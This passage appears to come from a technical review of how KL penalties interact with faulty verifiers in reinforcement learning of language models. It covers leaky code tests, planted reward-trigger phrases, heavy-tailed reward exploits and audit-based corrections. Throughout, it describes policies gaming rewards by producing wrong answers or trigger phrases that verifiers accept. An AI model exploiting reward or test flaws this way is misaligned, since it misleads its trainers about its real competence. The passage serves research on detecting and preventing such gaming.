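A small audit before training predicted which problems would produce the false positives. It sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger set. Across 216 problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training, or 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the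 rest.

The false positives were also concentrated, so fixing the tests for the worst 18 problems would have removed about half of them. But the audit of 16 programs per problem missed some faulty test suites, and programs written during training exposed 74 more.

#### How much of the rewarded code was wrong

A correct program can fail the larger set of tests, because those tests also have faults. The study therefore classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules that a person had approved. Of these, 47.6% were definitely wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for reasons such as a defective extra test, an invalid input, a different output convention or a time limit. Since false positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs, about 7% of rewarded programs were definitely wrong.

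That estimate depends heavily on the rules. An early version put the share at 68.8%, and later versions lowered it as the author found more faults in the larger test suite. A trainer who simply counts failures on a stricter suite could overstate the problem by a factor of two.

#### Why the errors did not grow

Training put pressure on the policy to write wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong or suspect code received a positive advantage. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

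One explanation is that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs on most of the problems examined, so the tests rewarded existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones. The mistakes also had no common form. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different. A bug that passes the tests for one problem is unlikely to help with another, whereas in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a single word earned the reward on every problem, so each success strengthened the same habit.

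#### Replications and limits

The study repeated the experiment with two other models, under plans fixed in advance.

| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged problems, points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The audit's predictions therefore held up in all three, although the Llama classification was checked less than the others. A possible sign of harm in the Qwen runs did not hold up. In those runs, the hardened arm did 1.60 points better on the unseen problems with leaky tests and only 0.03 points better on the other unseen problems. Five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and in the DeepSeek runs the leaky arm did better by 1.39 points.

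False positives did not grow in the 800-step runs mentioned earlier, but those runs covered only the two replication models, with three seeds per arm. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek Coder, although the Llama test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and one family of problems. The longer run reused the same 250 problems, so it did not test new kinds of fault. A stronger model might find a shortcut that works across many test suites, which none of these small models did. The results support training small models on slightly faulty tests without a penalty, provided that the trainer measures progress on unseen problems with better tests. They do not establish that larger models, or agents working on whole software projects, would behave the same way.

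### Does an error's structure matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors determines how they affect training, while the error rate determines how severe the effect is. Random errors mostly slow learning, persistent errors that the policy can't exploit do limited damage, and exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse.

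Egashira and colleagues provide the best support, because they compared different errors on one task with the same models. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting a single word lowered it by 85. Rejecting nearly every correct answer at the start caused only a delay. Ranking these verifiers by their initial error rates would not have predicted the results. This also helps explain why some papers call imperfect verifiers good enough while others call noisy data destructive, since the first group mostly studied random flips and the second studied repeated wrong answers.

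Structure and rate are harder to separate than the conclusion implies. The errors triggered by "reason step by" and "let me verify" have the same structure, and the phrases differed mainly in how often the untrained model wrote them. With "python", training collapsed when the trigger was rewarded 100% of the time but was nearly normal at 50%. Both quantities are rates, although neither is the overall false positive rate that an audit usually reports. An audit that breaks down error rates by form of answer should therefore also record how often the policy writes each form.

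Overall accuracy is still informative when it is low. Lv and colleagues trained policies against reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, with largely the same settings as in their maths runs. The policies trained with the 85% and 75% models were nearly equal, with a net advantage of 4 percentage points for the former, but the policy trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

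Gupta and Joshi's definition of an exploitable error also risks being circular. They call a persistent false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, which trainers usually discover by training. Gupta and Joshi classify the leaky MBPP tests as errors that the policy could not exploit, but the experiment shows only that three small models did not exploit them. Conditional advantage and initial frequency could be used to predict exploitation before training. So far, however, the evidence for them comes from planted phrases on one arithmetic task, and a trainer can calculate them only for triggers that someone has already thought of.

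The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results rest on one seed or one pairing of policy and judge. The evidence is strong enough to warn against judging a verifier by its average error rate, but not yet to predict reliably what a particular verifier will do.

### Penalty strength and verifier errors together

Gupta and Joshi describe no study that varies both the strength of the KL penalty and the reliability of the verifier, and none of the experiments with flipped verdicts, planted triggers or leaky tests varies both. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes has no column for the penalty. The evidence discussed earlier that random errors lower final accuracy under a fixed penalty is theoretical or comes from runs with a single value of β.

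At a J of 0.8, *Noise-corrected GRPO* reported losses of 3.2 and 5.6 points with β at 0.01. In the Python experiment, which set β to zero, flipping the verdicts on individual responses or tests at the same J led to losses of 3.0 to 4.6 points. These similar losses give no sign that a small KL penalty makes much difference, but the comparison can't settle the question because the papers used different tasks, models and clipping.

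A collapse without a KL penalty does not show that a penalty would have prevented it. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses, so the nearest policy that always writes it is −ln 0.128, or 2.1 nats, from the reference. For a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is 1.6 nats away. A KL budget between those two values would allow the correct solution and prevent the policy from writing the phrase every time, but that range is narrow. For a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time, always solving it takes 2.3 nats, and any budget that large would also allow the policy to write the phrase every time.

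## Errors that a limit on divergence does not contain

When the wrong way to earn a reward is about as close to the reference model as the right way, no KL budget can rule out the wrong one and still allow the right one. Some errors are even harder to contain, because a tighter penalty reduces useful learning without removing the error.

### Rewards with extreme outliers

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They proved that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any KL limit above zero and any target, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward that reaches the target.

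Suppose that the reference model has a probability of 1/t² of writing a response that scores above t. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million. Now multiply the probability of all those responses by the same factor, so that together they make up 0.1% of the policy's output, and scale the others down slightly to compensate. The divergence is

KL = 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

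One response in a thousand now scores above 10,000, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points. The actual gain is about 20, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000 with this tail. Moving further out along the tail brings a larger gain for less divergence:

| Responses made more likely | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in proxy reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
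| Scores above 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0105 |
| Scores above 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 0.01% | 200 | 0.0017 |
| Scores above 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.001% | 2,000 | 0.0002 |

Raising β doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed. In the tilted-reference formula, Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite at every β. No policy is optimal, because another always scores higher. A hard limit on the KL, or a controller that holds it at a target, also allows policies with ever higher scores.

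Catastrophic Goodhart is usually less harmful than its name suggests. In the example, at least 99.9% of the output is as good as before. If true quality has no extreme outliers of its own, its average barely moves, and the policy ends up about as good as the reference. The limit on KL therefore still contains the average harm, but it does not make true reward rise with the proxy reward. A random audit would probably miss the rare responses that did change, but their scores would stand out in the training log.

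The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, because a policy can then make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its responses fall. Once the proxy reward is large, letting quality fall raises it much more than exploiting less often does.

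Selecting responses by a score threshold instead of penalizing KL has the same problem. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward and is independent of it, then almost every response that clears a very high threshold does so because of its error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses falls back to the reference model's average.

### Light tails help only if the error is independent

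With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. The persistent Gaussian error discussed earlier is one such case.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions that sound sufficient are not. Suppose that true rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except on middling responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the very highest scores belong to middling responses with lucky noise. Raising the threshold forever brings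 the average true reward only to 1, because responses near the top of the middling band need the least luck. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but its conclusion that the true reward stops growing is right either way.)

This kind of dependence may explain why the true reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy optimized for high error may pick up features that people actively dislike. They also do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

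The experiments used two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly Gaussian, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the experiments also included a search for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a very small KL divergence was enough to reach enormous scores. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving it.

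A verifier that gives 0 or 1 can't produce this failure, because its average reward can't exceed 1 and a vanishing KL allows only a vanishing change in the acceptance rate. The same is true if a pass is worth 10 points, as in *Tulu 3*. The failure becomes possible again when the reward has no fixed limit, as with a trading profit. Clipping each response's score removes the outliers, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. Clipping is harmful when the outliers are real, because a trading agent then gets the same reward for a huge gain as for any other gain above the limit, and likewise for losses.

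### When accepted errors gain on correct responses

Bounding the reward doesn't help when a wrong response earns as much as a correct one. Moya and colleagues analyse this case for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They ask when the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows under exact gradient training with no KL penalty.

For each kind of response, take the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that kind fastest. Write s_G for the direction for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Then q grows if and only if

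(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly when they are more common.

The first term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. Suppose correct responses sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still. Training that moves the policy from rejected responses towards correct ones also makes it more confident, which favours the errors, so leakage is positive. If accepted errors sound less confident than correct responses, the same training works against them and leakage is negative.

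A simulation with a simple policy shows how the two terms oppose each other. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses, leakage was −1 and the hack bias was 4q, so the terms cancel at q = 0.25. The verifier's reward rose in every case. Starting from q = 0.1, acceptance and correctness both improved throughout. Starting from 0.3, correctness improved at first and later fell, and starting from 0.5, it fell from the beginning.

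Correctness can improve at first as q grows, because the verifier accepts more responses. It falls once the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed whether and when correctness fell. Starting from q = 0.3, leakage of −3 prevented any fall, and leakage of +1 made it happen earlier. Auditors therefore can't predict whether accepted errors will spread just by counting them.

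### Why the penalty can't tell the errors apart

As explained earlier, training records can't reveal whether a verifier accepts any wrong responses. Moya and colleagues show that knowing errors exist doesn't help much in identifying them. When a verifier accepts two methods of solving a problem and only one is right, the rewards, gradients and sampled responses in the training run would not change if the other method were right instead. Any rule for guessing from these records which method is wrong therefore makes the same guess in both cases, so it has at least an even chance of being wrong in one of them.

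Because of the swap, an update that makes only the first method less likely removes errors in one case and correct responses in the other. So no procedure that relies only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

A KL penalty shares this limit because it depends only on the policy and the reference, and swapping the labels changes neither. As explained earlier, equally rewarded responses have the same probability ratio at the optimum as in the reference, whatever β is. This also follows from a formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models. Returning to that ratio helps if ordinary training has amplified the errors, but hurts if training has already made them rarer than in the reference.

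The penalty does limit the total change. If exact gradient training starts from the reference, the KL cannot exceed (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of accepted errors then changes by at most √(KL/2). Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of responses at the start and a trainer wants to guarantee that accepted errors rise by no more than 5 percentage points. The KL must then stay within 0.005 nats, which requires a β of at least 140. The same inequality would also limit the gain in correct responses to 5 points. At a β of 0.05, the KL bound is 14 nats, which is too loose to give a useful guarantee.

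Other penalties have the same limitation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalizes large reward gradients, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. With one labelling of responses as correct or wrong, a strong penalty of this kind reduced errors without losing correct responses during less than a quarter of the run, and weaker ones never did. With the labels swapped, training without the penalty did so throughout the run and the strong penalty never did, so tuning the penalty changed which labelling benefited.

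These are worst-case results, which assume that any accepted response could be wrong. A trainer usually knows more than that. For instance, a trainer who knows that a correct program shouldn't hard-code the test answers can rule out many of the labellings the proof depends on. A penalty may also work well on a particular task, although the proofs show that the verifier's feedback alone can't guarantee it.

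### Correcting the update with audits

Labels from outside the verifier break the tie. *Projected audit correction*, the method that Moya and colleagues propose, adds four steps to each update:

1. Choose some accepted responses at random and check whether they are correct.
2. Use the errors found to estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more likely. If only a quarter of accepted responses are checked, count each error four times.
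3. Remove the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
4. Subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

The third step is the projection. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so a correction that makes errors less likely without changing total acceptance must make correct responses more likely by the same amount. Without the projection, the method amounts to lowering the reward of responses that an audit finds wrong.

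The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten contained an error, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with β at zero. The table gives percentages of responses to new prompts, averaged over five seeds.

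| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses used an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and reduced accuracy by only two points. Projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

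None of these runs included a KL penalty, but the formula for the optimal policy suggests what one could have done. The penalty would have kept the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted at its starting value of 30.5 to 39.1. If that ratio were the same on every prompt, accuracy could have reached at most about 44%, which is far above the 2.2% from plain GRPO but still far below the results with 72 labels.

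The task favoured auditing because it had one planted shortcut, the model already used it often, and a program supplied perfect labels. An auditor who missed the same errors as the verifier would not help, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 responses would rarely appear among 72 labelled ones. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a modest number of labels can fix an error that no choice of β could remove.

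### Small changes in behaviour, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) raise a different objection in *Correlated Proxies*, about agents that act over many steps. The usual penalty compares the *action distributions* of the policy and the reference, meaning what each would do in a given situation. It can miss how often the policy reaches each situation, which they call its *occupancy measure*.

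In one of their examples, an agent controls the insulin of a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL at each step is only 0.004 nats, but after 50 steps the chance of having made the mistake is 64% for the trained policy and 39% for the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement over the reference in every environment.

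Averaging the KL over time causes part of this problem. The KL summed over the whole episode is 0.12 nats in this example, so by Pinsker's inequality the chance of any outcome can change by at most 25 percentage points, and the actual change is 24. This objection doesn't apply to a language model that writes a single response, because the total KL over its tokens already equals the divergence between whole responses. It matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment responds and several sequences of actions can lead to the same situation.

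#### A penalty calculated from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the *χ² divergence*, which for a single-turn model is

χ² = (average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the policy) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response made 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 0.0105 to 0.0002 nats from the top of the table to the bottom, while χ² rises from 100 to a million.

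*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a related result for Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a logarithmic version of χ². Limiting Rényi divergence keeps proxy gains bounded for many heavy-tailed rewards, though the theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t².

With χ², the strength of the penalty follows directly from the reliability of the reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. If r is positive, then

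true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² )

To prove the bound, we first scale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The quantity "proxy minus r times true" then has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this limit to that quantity and rearranging gives the bound.

A trainer can therefore maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.44 for a correlation r of 0.9, 0.71 for 0.7 and 0.87 for 0.5, so a less reliable reward needs a heavier penalty. Unlike the earlier formula c = β/R, this one gives a positive penalty even when drift does no harm in itself, because the penalty is set for the worst pattern of errors consistent with the measured correlation.

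In the running example with responses A, B and C, the correlation is 0.41 and λ is 0.55. The best policy under the χ² penalty gives A a probability of 0.735, C 0.265 and B zero. Its true reward is 0.735, compared with about 0.63 for the best KL-penalized policy at any β. The χ² penalty is large for multiplying the probability of C, which is rare, and small for moving probability from B to A. The resulting policy is 0.41 nats from the reference, so a KL limit below that would have excluded it. The KL-penalized policy at β = 1 is less than half as far from the reference, but its true reward was 0.61.

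The guarantee compares the policy only with the reference, and in some environments no policy can raise the bound above zero even though better policies exist. Estimating r requires trusted scores for a sample of the reference model's responses.

#### Results in four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on simulated control tasks and on a language model, where a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic scores are in thousands.

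| | Glucose | Pandemic policy | Traffic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| χ² on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | same as on actions |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | – |

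On the glucose task, penalizing divergence in occupancy recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward, while penalizing divergence in actions recovered none. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy. For the language model, the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs with different seeds. Divergence in occupancy is harder to measure, because it requires training a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference's. The researchers chose each coefficient by the true reward it achieved, so the table shows how each penalty performs when well tuned.

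### What the penalty still does

The same table also contains the best evidence for the ordinary penalty. Without any penalty, the true reward collapsed on all four tasks. With a KL penalty on actions, it stayed close to the reference or above it, even though this method has no general guarantee. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a similar benefit with an ordinary reward model, where policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than policies trained without one. The paper then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, after which the penalty was unnecessary. So repairing the reward may be better than limiting drift, but a trainer who hasn't repaired it has good reason to keep the limit.

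The penalty is most useful against errors that start out rare. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and 0.1% of the time makes a certain error that the reward accepts. The table shows the highest probability each could reach if the policy used all of its allowed divergence to make it more likely.

| KL budget, nats | The error | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 51% |
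| 1 | 22% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |

A KL budget of 1 nat allows nearly all the useful learning while preventing the error from becoming dominant. No budget can do this when the error is as common as the correct answer, as it was in the digit task.

Holding an error at a moderate level also makes it easier to find before it does much damage. An audit of 100 random responses has a 10% chance of catching an error that occurs 0.1% of the time, but a 98% chance once training has raised it to 4%. Without a penalty, the error might go from 4% of responses to nearly all of them between two audits.

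The KL penalty starts to slow the learning of an error only after the policy has drifted from the reference model, because the penalty's gradient is zero there. The penalty also slows correct learning, so the delay is useful only if someone uses the extra time to check the responses that are earning reward.

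## Reasons to stay near the reference even when the reward is sound

A KL penalty can be useful even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The earlier formulas for the penalty coefficient start from the β that would suit a perfect reward, which is above zero only if drift is harmful in itself. A model that drifts from the reference can lose skills that the reward doesn't measure, become less likely to refuse harmful requests, or give less varied answers. But the penalty also has a hidden drawback, because it can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to what the model does.

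### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings, and tested it on six benchmarks of other skills, including common sense and coding. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As scores on the new task rose, scores on the six benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only by losing old skills, most severely in the maths runs.

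KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image classifier that was trained to tell even digits from odd ones and tested on how well it still recognized clothing. No measure of change in the classifier's weights or activations explained more than 58%. These figures are for KL with the original model first, but the usual direction, with the trained model first, did nearly as well in the classifier, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the least KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm, at least in the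 classifier.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and a number puzzle (Countdown). The table shows their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two of these tasks. The drop is the average fall in score on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Training method | KL, MMLU | Drop, MMLU | KL, Countdown | Drop, Countdown |
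|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Imitating a 70B model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO drifted least and forgot least. But GRPO on Countdown drifted more than ten times as far as the first method did on MMLU. GRPO lost less than a point, while the first method lost 14 points. Across all the models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. A KL reading from one task therefore can't be converted into an expected loss on another.

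The 2026 tests disagree too. *GFT* (2026) found the same ranking as Shenfeld and colleagues, with supervised fine-tuning drifting furthest and forgetting most. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each combination of model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more old skills than a supervised one, even though its KL was larger. Their experiment doesn't test the original claim cleanly, because they measured KL on old tasks instead of the new one and started the reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

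### Whether the penalty prevents forgetting

Even if KL predicts forgetting, adding a KL penalty may not reduce it. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found similar gains and losses except in Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that removing the penalty made little difference. But *Tulu 3* reported that average scores usually fell as β fell, in runs of up to 13 passes through the training problems. Chen and colleagues made two passes, so their models may have had less time to forget.

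The usual penalty may also measure drift on the wrong prompts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Without a penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task just after learning it, but 48.5% when tested again after training on all five. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty helped this model retain what it had learned, but the benefit was not consistent across the three model sizes, and the penalty always reduced learning.

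Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

reward range × √( response length × average KL per token / 2 )

where the KL compares the old and new policies on the *old* task's prompts. With a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.00001 nats per token guarantees a loss of at most 7 points. KL on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar.

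Their alternative needs no old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalizes changing them again later. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% just after learning each task and 67.3% at the end, compared with 70.1% and 55.9% for the best competing algorithm. A trainer who still has old prompts could instead measure the KL penalty on those. Lambert describes a related method from InstructGPT, which mixed next-word prediction on pretraining text into reinforcement learning to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks.

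### Why training on the model's own responses limits drift

Reinforcement learning is *on-policy* when it trains on responses that the current policy has just generated. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether on-policy training explains why reinforcement learning drifts so little, comparing four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method, which reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones, both stayed close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers both drifted further. The source of the responses therefore affected drift much more than whether the method learned from mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass.

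Suppose a reference model solves an equation by factoring 20% of the time, solves it with a formula 10% of the time and gets it wrong 70% of the time. The closest policy to the reference that is right 99% of the time keeps the 2-to-1 ratio between the two methods and has a KL of 1.14 nats. Imitating examples that use only the formula leads to a KL of at least 2.22 nats at the same accuracy. On-policy gradient training, with one adjustable logit for each of the three outcomes, reaches 99% at 1.35 nats. It moves less than imitation does because it raises the probability of methods the model already uses.

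Shenfeld and colleagues prove the stronger result that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the *closest* policy that always passes. Their proof models training as a series of exact projections, each of which finds a nearest policy. Ordinary gradient steps aren't exact projections, so the example ends at 1.35 nats instead of 1.14. On-policy training tends to stay close to the reference, but there is no fixed limit on how far it can move.

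The tendency also depends on how close the new task is to what the policy already does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new skills as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. In that model, KL-regularized reinforcement learning disturbs the old peak only where the two overlap, while supervised training on only new data eventually erases it. Chen and colleagues simulated a similar model and found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

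### Refusals after training on maths and code

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether RLVR does this. They compared six Qwen2.5 models trained on maths or code with their starting models, using 1,418 unsafe prompts from five datasets. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. It rose by an average of 25 points in two models trained instead on worked examples of reasoning.

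Cho and colleagues explain the result with an independence condition. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses to a prompt, those that succeed at the task are exactly as likely to be safe as those that fail. The optimal policy reweights responses by success alone, so the share of safe responses stays the same at any β. More generally, if s is a response's safety and w is exp(success/β), then

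change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

with both calculated under the reference model.

When the condition fails, safety can rise or fall. Suppose half of the responses succeed, and 85% of the successes but 95% of the failures are safe, so the reference model is safe 90% of the time. The optimal policy is safe 87.7% of the time at β = 1, and 85% as β approaches zero. A stronger penalty reduces this loss of safety, even though the reward for success is perfectly accurate. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change, √χ², but for small β in this example it equals 100 percentage points, so it excludes no possible change.

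Refusals most likely weaken because the same weights produce the responses to all prompts, which the theory leaves out. The maths and code training did not include the unsafe prompts, which had no right answer to reward. An exact optimum would leave the policy unchanged on them, whatever happened on the maths prompts. In a real network, training on one kind of prompt can change the responses to the other, as with forgetting.

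Some increases in harm also don't show in the averages. On the largest dataset, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful responses rose in four of the six models. It fell only in the two that started from a specialized maths model, which had given harmful responses 62.6% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter model it rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond sampling error. The two supervised models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 27.5% and 50.3%, but they also learned far more, with scores on the 2024 AIME rising from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the RLVR model reached only 16.7%. A fair comparison would match the gains in maths. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a β of 0.0001 or 0.001 and report no runs without a penalty, so the study doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

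### Variety among correct answers

As explained earlier, gradient training tends to favour the most common of several equally rewarded responses. In the equation example, factoring starts out twice as common as the formula, and becomes 5 times as common at 90% accuracy and 14 times as common at 99%. The formula's share of all responses rises from 10% to a peak of about 17% at around 75% accuracy, then falls to 6.5%. This loss of variety doesn't lower the score on that equation, but it can hurt performance on later problems that only the formula solves, and it makes sampling several answers less useful.

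*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a more optimistic theory, in which reinforcement learning amplifies every strategy that works on the training task, while supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in its examples. In the equation example, both strategies do become more common at first, and the rarer one starts to decline only once accuracy passes about 75%.

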